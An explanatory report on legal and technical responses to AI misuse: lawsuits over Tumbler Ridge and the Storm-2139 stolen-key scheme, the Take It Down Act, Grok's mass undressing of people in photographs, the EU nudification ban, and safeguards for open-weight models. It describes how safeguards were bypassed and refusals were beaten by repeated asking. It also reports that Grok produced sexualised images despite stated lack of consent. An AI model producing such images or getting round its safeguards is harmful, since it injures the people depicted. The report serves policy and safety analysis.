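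The families of Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven suits in federal court in California, where OpenAI is based. Students and teachers who had witnessed the attack filed another 30 in September. The plaintiffs want compensation, punitive damages and OpenAI's internal documents on the decision not to call the police, according to paNOW's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). The Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation.

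OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It said the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Three days after that report, the province sued OpenAI in California. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the decision not to report Van Rootselaar was made there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province wants money for a new school and other costs of the attack, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

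OpenAI had refused to give the province the conversations. In early December a judge ordered their release and allowed only narrow redactions, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI filed its motion on the duty to warn a few days later.

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. The negligence claim depends largely on whether the company had a duty to call the police, and the aiding and abetting claim on what ChatGPT did for her. OpenAI's 1,800 refusals support its argument that it did not help her, but they are a weaker defence against the negligence claim because they suggest that the company had warning.

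A ruling for the plaintiffs on negligence would probably lead to many more referrals to police. American law lets providers disclose users' data voluntarily in an emergency but does not require them to. If a company were liable for attacks it failed to report but not for needless police visits, its lawyers would advise it to report almost every doubtful case. A court could limit this by confining the duty to cases where the company's own reviewers had found a serious danger, but companies might then review fewer conversations to avoid liability.

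## Microsoft's lawsuit against the sellers of stolen AI access

Unlike the provider in the Tumbler Ridge cases, which is the defendant, Microsoft brought this case itself. In December 2024, it sued ten unidentified people over a service that used API keys stolen from Microsoft's customers to resell access to AI models. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

Microsoft says its investigation began in July 2024, when staff discovered that someone had stolen a customer's key to an image generator and was using it to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. Staff cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. The lawsuit that followed was Microsoft's first against people who make harmful AI content.

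### Creators, providers and users

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses through its cloud service, Azure. An Azure API key is a random string of 52 letters and numbers. It can leak when a developer publishes code and forgets to remove the key.

The group collected its keys from public sources, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*. But Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes the exact method as unknown and adds that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in breached data. The victims included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

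Microsoft divides the group into three roles. Creators wrote software that let people use the stolen keys and helped them get around Azure's safeguards. Providers adapted this software and sold access to it, often at several price levels, with instructions for making forbidden images. Users bought access and made the images. According to an anonymous tip to Microsoft's lawyers, one such service had more than 3,500 users.

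Azure's image generator already had several layers of protection. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from its training data, classifiers checked both the request and the result, and the system rewrote prompts to make them safer. The users still obtained thousands of images that broke the rules. Microsoft hasn't said how many requests the safeguards blocked, so we can't work out how often they failed.

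Some users apparently just wanted AI that someone else was paying for. Microsoft is also suing three people, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, who used the stolen access but don't seem to have made anything forbidden with it.

### Why a ban hits the wrong person

When Azure's automated systems flag repeated abuse, Microsoft employees may review it. If they confirm it, Microsoft emails the customer, usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem, and can suspend or close the account if the abuse is severe or continues. When the key is stolen, as in the ShinyHunters case, these measures apply to the victim instead of the thief.

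Microsoft also accuses the group of draining its customers' balances, partly to avoid paying for the service. The man with the ransom program in the earlier example lost about $200 when he was banned, but a key thief loses almost nothing because the subscription and the identity behind it belong to someone else.

Cancelling the key works better, since Microsoft can give the customer a new one. Microsoft says it replaced these customers' keys in September 2024, three months before it sued, and that this ended the group's use of them. But Microsoft has to notice each theft first, and by then the thief may have made hundreds of images.

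Azure also offers a safer way to sign in, which uses managed user identities instead of a fixed key. Microsoft recommends it for software in regular use, but the key remains the default for most Azure services. Changing the default would probably make the thefts harder, though customers would have more work setting up their software.

### The claims

Microsoft filed the suit in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. The amended version, from February 2025, contains seven claims.

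| Law | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants used its computers without permission and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (two claims) | They bypassed the controls protecting its software, and supplied others with tools to do the same |
| Lanham Act, on trademarks | Hidden data in the images named Microsoft as their source, which could mislead people |
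| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) | They ran a joint enterprise through repeated fraud |
| Virginia law on trespass to property | They interfered with its computers |
| Virginia law on interference with contracts | They knowingly disrupted its contracts by draining customers' accounts |

The central wrong in these claims is the theft of access, so Microsoft can also sue the three users who made nothing forbidden. None of the claims depends on the images being sexual or on the celebrities not having agreed to them. If a paying customer had made the same pictures through his own account, most of the claims would not apply. The celebrities aren't parties to the suit, and Microsoft has kept their names out of it.

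The copyright claims let Microsoft ask for between $200 and $2,500 per violation instead of proving its actual losses. It alleges at least 2,500 violations under each of the two claims, so each claim could be worth between $500,000 and $6.25 million. It also asks the court to triple its damages under RICO.

Microsoft had to explain why a court in Virginia should hear a case against people who mostly live abroad. It pointed out that the group had used .org and .net web addresses, and that the organisations managing all such addresses have their headquarters in Reston, Virginia. The group had also copied images to a rented server in the state. The organisations' location also matters in practice, because an American court can't easily make a man in Iran take down his website, but it can order a company in Virginia to redirect the address.

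### From a seized website to four names

The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which together allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. The case stayed secret until 10 January 2025, presumably so that the group couldn't move the site first. Microsoft wanted the site partly for evidence. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the site would help the company identify the people involved, learn how they made money and find more of their infrastructure.

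After the case became public, members of the group speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were. One post gave the real first name of the Iranian defendant, which had leaked through his accounts on programming sites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile. Others published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers.

Several suspected members of the scheme wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quotes a message claiming that the people Microsoft was suing "don't even sell anything" and directing the company to a chat server that allegedly offered Azure access for over $100. Such tips can be useful, but the writer may have been a defendant shifting the blame or a seller hoping to get rid of a competitor.

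On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four men, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleges that the man in Iran controlled stolen keys and the website and code for one of the main tools. The man in Hong Kong allegedly adapted another tool to work with Google's cloud and what appear to be stolen Google keys. Microsoft says the other two ran versions that reached several companies' AI services.

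Microsoft also traced one person to Illinois and another to Florida but did not name them, to avoid interfering with potential criminal investigations. For the same reason, it dropped its claims against the person in Illinois, but kept the right to sue again. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* described those investigations as pending, though Microsoft had called them only potential. As a result, the four people whose names are public are all people American police can't simply arrest.

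At the time, Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals. Microsoft (2025) later reported that it had sent them in March 2025 to the US Justice Department, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol.

### No reported outcome

Almost two years after Microsoft sued, neither the company nor the press has reported a judgment, settlement, arrest or criminal charge in the case. Law360's page tracking the case, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), lists one news article, from January 2025.

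Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline of the company's actions against cybercrime, runs to June 2026. Its entry on this group mentions the court order and the seizure but no arrests. Microsoft has added later arrests and prison sentences to the entries on other cases, so it would probably have added any here. But prosecutors could still be investigating or could have filed charges under seal, and the court may have issued a judgment that nobody publicised.

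If the defendants never respond, the court can decide the case without them. In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-8* (2015), the same Virginia court gave Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against defendants who had not appeared. A similar judgment in this case would give Microsoft a lasting order against the group's infrastructure, and perhaps a right to damages that it would struggle to collect.

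### What a civil suit can do

A company can start a civil suit without waiting for a prosecutor, and can sue people before it knows their names. Microsoft gained control of a website within weeks and identified four people in just over two months. The suit also damaged trust within the group, which matters because a reseller depends on other people for software, keys and customers.

It is harder to tell whether the suit stopped anyone. Microsoft had already replaced the stolen keys in September, though it alleges that the scheme continued in some form until at least January 2025. On the day it named the four men, Microsoft said publicly that its legal action had powerfully deterred the group. In its complaint of the same date, it told the court that the defendants would probably resume their attacks if they got more keys. Both statements were useful to Microsoft, which had to show a continuing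 threat to get an injunction. The reactions it cites show that members were frightened, but not that they gave up.

Microsoft has measured the effect of seizures in another case, involving pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a program for testing security that criminals use to control hacked computers. After the first seizures, it sent more than 238,000 takedown notices to hosting companies. The average number of control servers fell by 68% and their average lifespan from 49 days to 18, but Microsoft saw numbers rise again between March and July 2025. Seizures can therefore reduce this kind of crime, but only if the company keeps making them. Microsoft has published no comparable figures for Storm-2139.

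A civil court also can't send anyone to prison for the thefts, and any damages it awards may be hard to collect from defendants abroad, which is the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described. The man in Britain has the most to fear of the four, because the British police have Microsoft's evidence and could arrest him. For the man in Iran, even a $6.25 million award might only make it risky to keep money abroad.

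Prosecutors in the defendant's own country can change this. A month before the Storm-2139 suit, the same Virginia court made public a restraining order against a man in Egypt who allegedly sold kits for building fake login pages, according to Crowell & Moring (2024), the law firm that represented Microsoft. Microsoft seized 240 websites. In February 2026, an Egyptian court sentenced the man and other members of his group to two to three years in prison and fines of about $30,000. The American suit alone could not have put him in prison, but Microsoft had his name from the start and Egypt was willing to prosecute.

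### The trade since the lawsuit

Microsoft's timeline lists no later suit over resold AI access. The closest comparison is Microsoft's May 2026 case against a group it calls Fox Tempest, which sold certificates that made malware look like trustworthy software. According to Internet Cases' *Computer Crime*, Microsoft alleged that two of the defendants had opened more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to get the certificates. Microsoft again relied on RICO, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and trademark law, and added a claim for breach of contract. The court ordered a domain registrar to block access to a web address.

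Account ownership is the important difference between the cases. Fox Tempest had opened its own accounts, so Microsoft could close them without harming an honest customer, and the defendants were bound by a contract they had accepted. A provider has neither advantage when the keys are stolen.

The trade in stolen AI access has continued. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the security company Bitsight had found an automated hacking tool, sold on criminal forums, that ran on stolen keys. In November 2026, Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* described a market for stolen access to AI models, a crime now commonly known as LLMjacking.

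According to Google's figures, summarised in *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some lost $1 million before anyone cut off the access. One service, Jet Night, sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys. At that price, a seller would need almost 1,700 monthly subscriptions to take in what one victim can lose in a day. The seller can still profit because the victims pay for the computing.

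These losses grow every hour a stolen key works, whereas a lawsuit takes weeks or months. Microsoft advises customers to replace their keys regularly and set up alerts for unusual activity. A customer who notices the charges within an hour and cancels the key limits the damage without having to identify the thief.

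## Penalties for AI-made sexual images

Microsoft sued over stolen access, so the celebrities whom the thieves had depicted in sexual images gained nothing from the case. Newer laws deal with the images themselves. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish intimate images without consent and requires websites to remove them. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or sexual one.

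### What the Take It Down Act punishes

President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. The House had passed it by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate without objection, according to NAAG's *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025). Every state already had some protection against the sharing of intimate images, but not every state law mentions deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI). The federal Act covers both real images and "digital forgeries", its term for intimate images of an identifiable person created or altered with AI or other technology.

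The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) sets out what prosecutors have to prove. If a forgery shows an adult, the defendant must have knowingly published it without that person's consent, and must have intended or caused psychological, financial or reputational harm. The image also must not concern a matter of public interest or show something the person voluntarily exposed in public or commercially. If the image shows a child, consent is irrelevant, and prosecutors need to prove only that the defendant knowingly published it and meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone.

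The maximum prison terms depend on the victim's age and, for threats, on whether the image is real.

| Image | Publishing it | Threatening to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Real, of an adult | 2 years | 2 years |
| Forged, of an adult | 2 years | 18 months |
| Real, of a child | 3 years | 3 years |
| Forged, of a child | 3 years | 30 months |

The Act doesn't punish making an image, so a man who makes a nude picture of a colleague and keeps it on his phone has committed none of these offences. It's unclear whether he commits one by emailing it to one friend, because the Act doesn't define "publish". A court could decide that publishing means making something generally known, though at least one federal court has applied the word to direct messages on Twitter. Courts may also resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

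### How police caught James Strahler

In January 2025, a woman told police in Hilliard, Ohio, that she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026), which draws on local reporting and court records, reports that the messages included AI-made sexual images of her and threats of sexual assault. James Strahler, who lived in nearby Columbus, admitted to police that he had sent the messages. Police charged him with several misdemeanours, and he resumed stalking her after his release.

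Local police had few legal options. Kristen Winter, a detective on the case, says in A&E Crime + Investigation's *An Ohio Man Was the First to Be Convicted* that Ohio had no law against sexual extortion at the time, and that spreading the images was only a misdemeanour. In April, police seized Strahler's phone and found he had been targeting other women. They brought more misdemeanour charges, and he got out again on a $50,000 bond. More women came forward in June. Police arrested him on 12 June and turned the case over to the FBI, and he faced federal charges from 23 June.

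By then he had harassed at least six women over about six months. The prosecutors' press release, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, says he sent fake videos of one woman to her co-workers and demanded nude photos from his victims' mothers, threatening to share images of their daughters if they refused. He also made sexual images using the faces of boys from his community. He posted more than 700 images, some of real victims and some of animated figures, to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse.

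The published accounts trace the case to the women's complaints and the seized phone, and don't mention a tip from any AI company. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on that phone. If one provider had refused his requests or banned him, he could have tried many others. The prosecutors don't say which models made the images or whether any refused.

His behaviour after the first arrest doesn't fit neatly with research suggesting that the chance of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Police had identified him in January, he had confessed, and his victims could report him again at any time, yet he continued until he was in federal custody. The case of one obsessive offender can't disprove a general finding.

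### Which crimes carried the 15 years

In April 2026, Strahler became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, publishing digital forgeries and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. On 8 September, a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

The Take It Down Act could have supplied only a small part of that sentence. Its maximum terms for publishing are two years for images of adults and three for images of children. Federal cyberstalking carries up to five years, as the Plymouth Independent reported in a case against another man. If Strahler had received all three maximum terms, one after another, they would have added up to

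2 + 3 + 5 = 10 years

The obscenity offence must therefore account for at least five of the 15 years, assuming one count of each of the others. It could account for all 15 if the terms run at the same time. The U.S. Code (2010) punishes producing such images with five to 20 years in prison, under the same provision as some child pornography offences. That law is much older than today's image generators, and it applies whether an offender used AI, a camera or a pencil.

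The new Act also applied only to whatever he published at the end of his campaign, in the 24 days between 19 May and his arrest on 12 June, because a criminal law can't punish what someone did before it existed.

After the sentencing, US Attorney Dominick Gerace said that "significant prison time will result from this repulsive conduct", WHIO-TV reported. His statement may mislead other offenders and their victims, because someone who posts AI-made sexual images of adults, without stalking anyone or making images of children, faces at most two years in prison for each offence.

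The obscenity law has limits too. Cole reports that in August 2026, a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects the private possession at home of AI-made abuse images that don't depict a real child. The defendant still faces charges for producing and distributing such images. Strahler's case was much easier to prosecute because he used the faces of real boys and posted images online.

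### Later arrests and seized websites

On 20 May 2026, the FBI arrested a 51-year-old man in New Jersey and a 20-year-old man in Texas under the Act. According to *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York), the older man posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, which drew millions of views. The younger man allegedly posted about 113 albums showing around 50 women, some of whom weren't public figures, and these albums drew nearly a million views. Both men are presumed innocent, and each faces up to two years in prison.

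These cases test the Act better than Strahler's because they rest on publication alone. If the older man were convicted and given the full two years, his sentence would amount to about eight days for each woman. Prosecutors could seek a longer total sentence by charging separate counts, but they would have to prove harm, or intent to cause it, for each one.

Prosecutors have also targeted websites. In June, federal agents seized the web addresses of CFAKE and SOCFAKE, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of famous women. This was the first seizure of a web address under the Act, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey. Italian police had alerted the American investigators, who shared evidence with France under an international treaty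 on cybercrime. French police then arrested a suspect in Nice on French charges and seized cryptocurrency. Microsoft's civil suit also took a website offline, but this investigation led to an arrest abroad within days because French prosecutors had opened their own case.

State prosecutors have used the same approach. In September, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 sites with sexual images of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*).

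Seizing a site removes far more images than arresting one of its users. But the people who posted them may still have copies they can upload elsewhere.

Two legal scholars interviewed by A&E Crime + Investigation expect the publicity around Strahler to deter some people. One of them, Adam Scott Wandt of John Jay College, also warned that the behaviour is too common for federal prosecutors to take every case, and said that state laws are needed most. The expected penalty for most offenders therefore depends on local police and prosecutors, who in Strahler's case could bring only misdemeanour charges.

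### Removal within 48 hours

The second part of the Act applies to websites and apps that mainly host what their users post, and to those that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to give people a way to request removal. A valid request must identify the image and include a good-faith statement that the person didn't consent to its publication, a signature and contact details. The site or app must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving the request. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

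A victim doesn't have to identify the person who posted the image, prove that anyone meant harm, or wait for a prosecutor. But images can still draw many views in 48 hours. The Texas man's albums drew nearly a million views in a year, an average of more than 5,000 every two days. The 48 hours also don't start until the victim has discovered the images, and she has to make a new request if someone alters a picture slightly or posts it on another site.

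The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. In the week before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, to remind them of the duty. The FTC (2026) also opened a website where victims can report companies that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one.

On 20 May, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, saying they appeared to have no removal process. A company that doesn't comply risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If a site ignored valid requests about 360 albums, and each album counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $19 million. Large companies can pay such sums and have reason to avoid them. An anonymous nudification site run from abroad may be judgment-proof, in Shavell's sense.

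The letters also show a gap in the Act, which does not ban the tools themselves. The FTC therefore faulted these companies for failing to offer victims a way to have images removed. A nudification site could add a request form, answer requests promptly and continue to undress people in photographs. If it sends each picture straight to the customer without storing it, there is no stored image for the victim to ask it to remove.

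The removal duty seems to cover AI-made images, but this isn't certain. The Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which makes this reading more natural, and the FTC assumes it in its letters to nudification sites. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the criminal part of the Act refers to both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal part mentions only the former. A court might conclude that Congress left forgeries out on purpose.

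### The risk of false reports

Opponents of the Act object that people will use it to remove lawful material they dislike. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) argues that the removal duty may cover more content than the criminal offences do. A prosecutor has to show that an image isn't a matter of public concern, but a removal request needs only a statement that the person shown didn't consent. A politician might request the removal of an embarrassing news photograph. Even if it weren't an intimate image, the site would have two days to decide whether to remove it.

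The site's incentives favour removal. Suppose it thinks a request has only a 1% chance of being valid. If the FTC were certain to punish a wrong refusal with the maximum penalty, keeping the image up would have an expected cost of

0.01 × $53,088 ≈ $531

A site loses almost nothing by removing a post, since the Act protects a company that removes lawful material in good faith. The FTC won't pursue every mistake, and it can act only when a company fails to comply "reasonably". But one user's post is worth so little to a large site that even a small risk of a penalty can be reason enough to remove it.

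American copyright law has a similar removal system, but it lets the poster object and makes anyone who knowingly sends a false notice liable for the damage. The Take It Down Act has neither protection. Congress could add both without slowing the first removal, because the poster could object afterwards. A delay while the site investigates usually harms a real victim more than a wrongful removal harms the post's author, so the 48-hour limit is easier to defend than the lack of any remedy for false reports.

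### The images made with Grok

At the end of December 2025, many users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or transparent clothing, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly from its own X account. A&E Crime + Investigation reports that thousands of women were affected. Masnick (2026) notes on the technology blog Techdirt that some of the people Grok put in bathing suits were children.

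Nudification apps had made such images for years, but their customers had to find the app, often pay for it, and then post the result themselves. Grok made and published the image in one step, where the victim's followers could see it. xAI also owned X, so one company both provided the AI system and ran the platform.

Two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok's account had posted appeared in January 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images the account had posted over 11 days. With the help of an AI system, it classified about 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million images. It found 101 that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in the full set. Because the sample contained so few, the true figure could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000 through chance alone. The New York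 Times examined a similar period of nine days and more cautiously estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images were sexualised images of women.

Neither figure is a count of victims or crimes. The campaign group included images of people in swimwear and underwear, and didn't check the original photographs or the users' requests. Some users will have altered pictures of themselves, or of people who don't exist. Even if nine tenths of the images in the lower estimate were harmless, that would leave 180,000 from nine days. By comparison, the two men arrested in May had allegedly posted thousands of images and videos over a year.

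xAI responded in stages. On 9 January, it limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, although anyone could still use the separate Grok app. That gave X payment details for the users who remained, which makes them easier to identify, but it also meant that the company was charging for access to the feature. On 14 January, X said it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users as well, and that it would block the creation of such images in places where they are illegal.

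The new restrictions still had large gaps. Nine Reuters reporters submitted photographs of themselves and colleagues to Grok and told it that the people shown hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. Because the reporters had stated that consent was missing, hidden intent doesn't explain Grok's failure to refuse.

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok around 10 January and restoring access within weeks, after the company promised changes. California's attorney general, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations the same month. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the Commission up to 6% under its law on online platforms. Such cases are slow. The Commission opened an earlier case against X, over other matters, in December 2023 and imposed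 its first fine, €120 million, two years later.

The Take It Down Act was of limited use in January. Its removal duty didn't start until May. Its criminal provisions were in force, but they apply to a person who knowingly publishes an image. Here a user had asked for the picture and software had posted it, so a court would first have to decide who published it. A user who asks for an image knowing that it will appear in public seems easier to prosecute than the company. To convict the company, prosecutors would have to prove that it knew enough about particular images.

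### The EU ban on nudification apps

The European Union has since banned the tools themselves. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, in July 2026. It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. The European Commission announced in December that the ban had started to apply.

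The AI Act binds companies that supply an AI system in the EU, wherever they are based, and anyone who uses one professionally. It doesn't bind people who use AI only for personal purposes. A European who did what Strahler did would therefore be subject to his own country's criminal law, and the company that sold him the app would be liable for breaking the ban. A separate EU directive requires member states to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027.

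For a banned practice, the AI Act sets a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would risk a fine of €140 million, but a small nudification business with a turnover of €500,000 would risk only €35,000, which many such businesses could treat as a running cost. The authorities' power to order a product off the market is a greater threat to these businesses, if the authorities can find the operator or persuade app stores and payment companies to cut it off.

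General image generators are harder to regulate than apps that advertise undressing, because most of their uses are legitimate. In March 2026, during the negotiations over the ban, the European Parliament proposed exempting systems with effective measures to prevent users from making such images. Under such a standard, a company's legal position depends on how reliably its system refuses. Reuters' January tests, in which Grok complied with most requests, are the sort of evidence a regulator would want. But no image generator refuses every time, so someone has to decide how many failures make a safeguard ineffective.

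Minnesota has passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to overturn it on free speech grounds. Masnick thinks people should shun Grok and the nudification apps, but he calls the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. American courts protect speech more strongly than European courts, so a ban that survives in Europe might fail in the United States.

### Speed, reach and what the victim gets

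Punishing users, removing images and regulating providers help victims in different ways.

| | Punishing the user | Removal by the platform | Rules for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 months from the first complaint to the sentence in Strahler's case | 48 hours from a valid request | Days for a national block, often years for a fine |
| Reach | One offender, whatever tools he uses | One image and known identical copies on one site | Everyone who uses one company's tool |
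| What the victim gets | An end to the abuse while he is in prison, and possibly restitution | The image disappears from that site | Fewer new images, but no removal of old ones |

None of these laws reliably gives a victim compensation from a company. The law firm C.A. Goldberg, which represents victims, stresses in *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act* that the Act gives them no right to sue a platform for damages when it leaves an image online. Any penalty goes to the government. Since 2022, another federal law has let victims sue the person who disclosed an intimate image, but the Congressional Research Service says it is unsettled whether that law covers AI-made images. The EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to a regulator, but any fine goes to public funds.

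Provider rules reach the most people, and they are the only ones of the three that can stop an image from being made. If Grok had refused these requests in December, most of the images in the two estimates would never have appeared on X. Some users would have gone to another app, but many had probably acted on impulse because the tool was already in front of them. But a determined user can try one service after another, or run an image model on his own computer, where no provider can refuse him.

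Strahler was determined, and he sent images directly to the woman in Hilliard and her mother, so a removal request to a website would not have stopped the messages. To stop him, a ban on nudification tools would have had to cover nearly all of the hundred or more models on his phone. Only his arrest could protect her, and she waited from January to June because the first charges were too minor to keep him in jail.

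## Open-weight models: safeguards without a provider in between

James Strahler had more than 100 AI models to choose from. Someone who downloads the weights (trained parameters) of an open-weight model can manage with that one model, because no company can then cut off their access to it.

Suppose the man who wants to lock a dentist's patient records runs an open-weight model on his own machine. No classifier screens his requests unless he installs one. The developer receives no logs, so no reviewer can connect the encryption program with the ransom note, and there is no account to ban. The developer also can't withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, because taking a file off a website doesn't delete the copies people already have.

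The only remaining safeguard is the model's own refusal training, which further training can remove and which is often weak to begin with. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks but complied when the testers asked again a few times. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), on hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

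Many users of open models still depend on a company, because the largest models don't fit on ordinary computers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a good laptop. Most people therefore use such a model through Moonshot or a firm that rents out computers, and either could screen requests and keep logs. But a user can look for a host that does neither, or wait for a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that it takes a year or less for models that run on consumer graphics chips to match today's best models.

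### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try to build a model that has little dangerous knowledge, instead of teaching it to refuse. A model learns from text, so if nothing in its training explains how to make a virus spread more easily, an attacker who removes its refusals should gain very little. This approach is closer to Shavell's fence than refusal training is, and it doesn't depend on knowing who the user is.

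O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter had two stages. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 papers on risky biology, and a program searched every training document for them. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the training data. A small classifier could then read the rest and keep those about ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training text. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

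O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models exam questions on subjects close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. In the harder of two formats, where a model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

The filtered models also showed substantial resistance to learning the missing biology when the researchers retrained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant papers. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of dangerous subjects. It soon wore off even when the researchers retrained the model on harmless encyclopaedia text.

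Ten thousand steps of retraining is not much, as O'Brien and colleagues admit. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or $136 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. Good training text is harder to get. The collection used in the experiment, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers expect truly dangerous material to be even harder to assemble. This difficulty would stop most amateurs, but it would matter much less to a state weapons programme, which has its own biologists.

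Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing text. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a layman could answer only with the summary of a particular paper. Given the summary, the filtered models answered well. An agent that can search the web is in much the same position, although the model adds less when the user can find and read the paper himself. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied text, so it complements filtering. No combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together.

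These models were small and weaker than others of their size, and a multiple-choice exam is very different from laboratory work. But the comparison is unusually clean because the researchers controlled all of the models' training data.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried something similar on one of the most capable open models, with a much smaller effect. It had noticed that the successor to Kimi K3 got steadily better at hacking as training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the two sources Moonshot identified. Security material was mixed into the general text used midway through training, and the reinforcement learning that followed included a set of security exercises. Moonshot removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

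It then measured the difference on a test of its own. Each task gives the model a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint. To pass, the model has to turn the flaw into an attack that runs the attacker's code, with the software's usual protections switched on. It gets three attempts. The test therefore measures how well a model exploits known flaws, not how well it finds new ones. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

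| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

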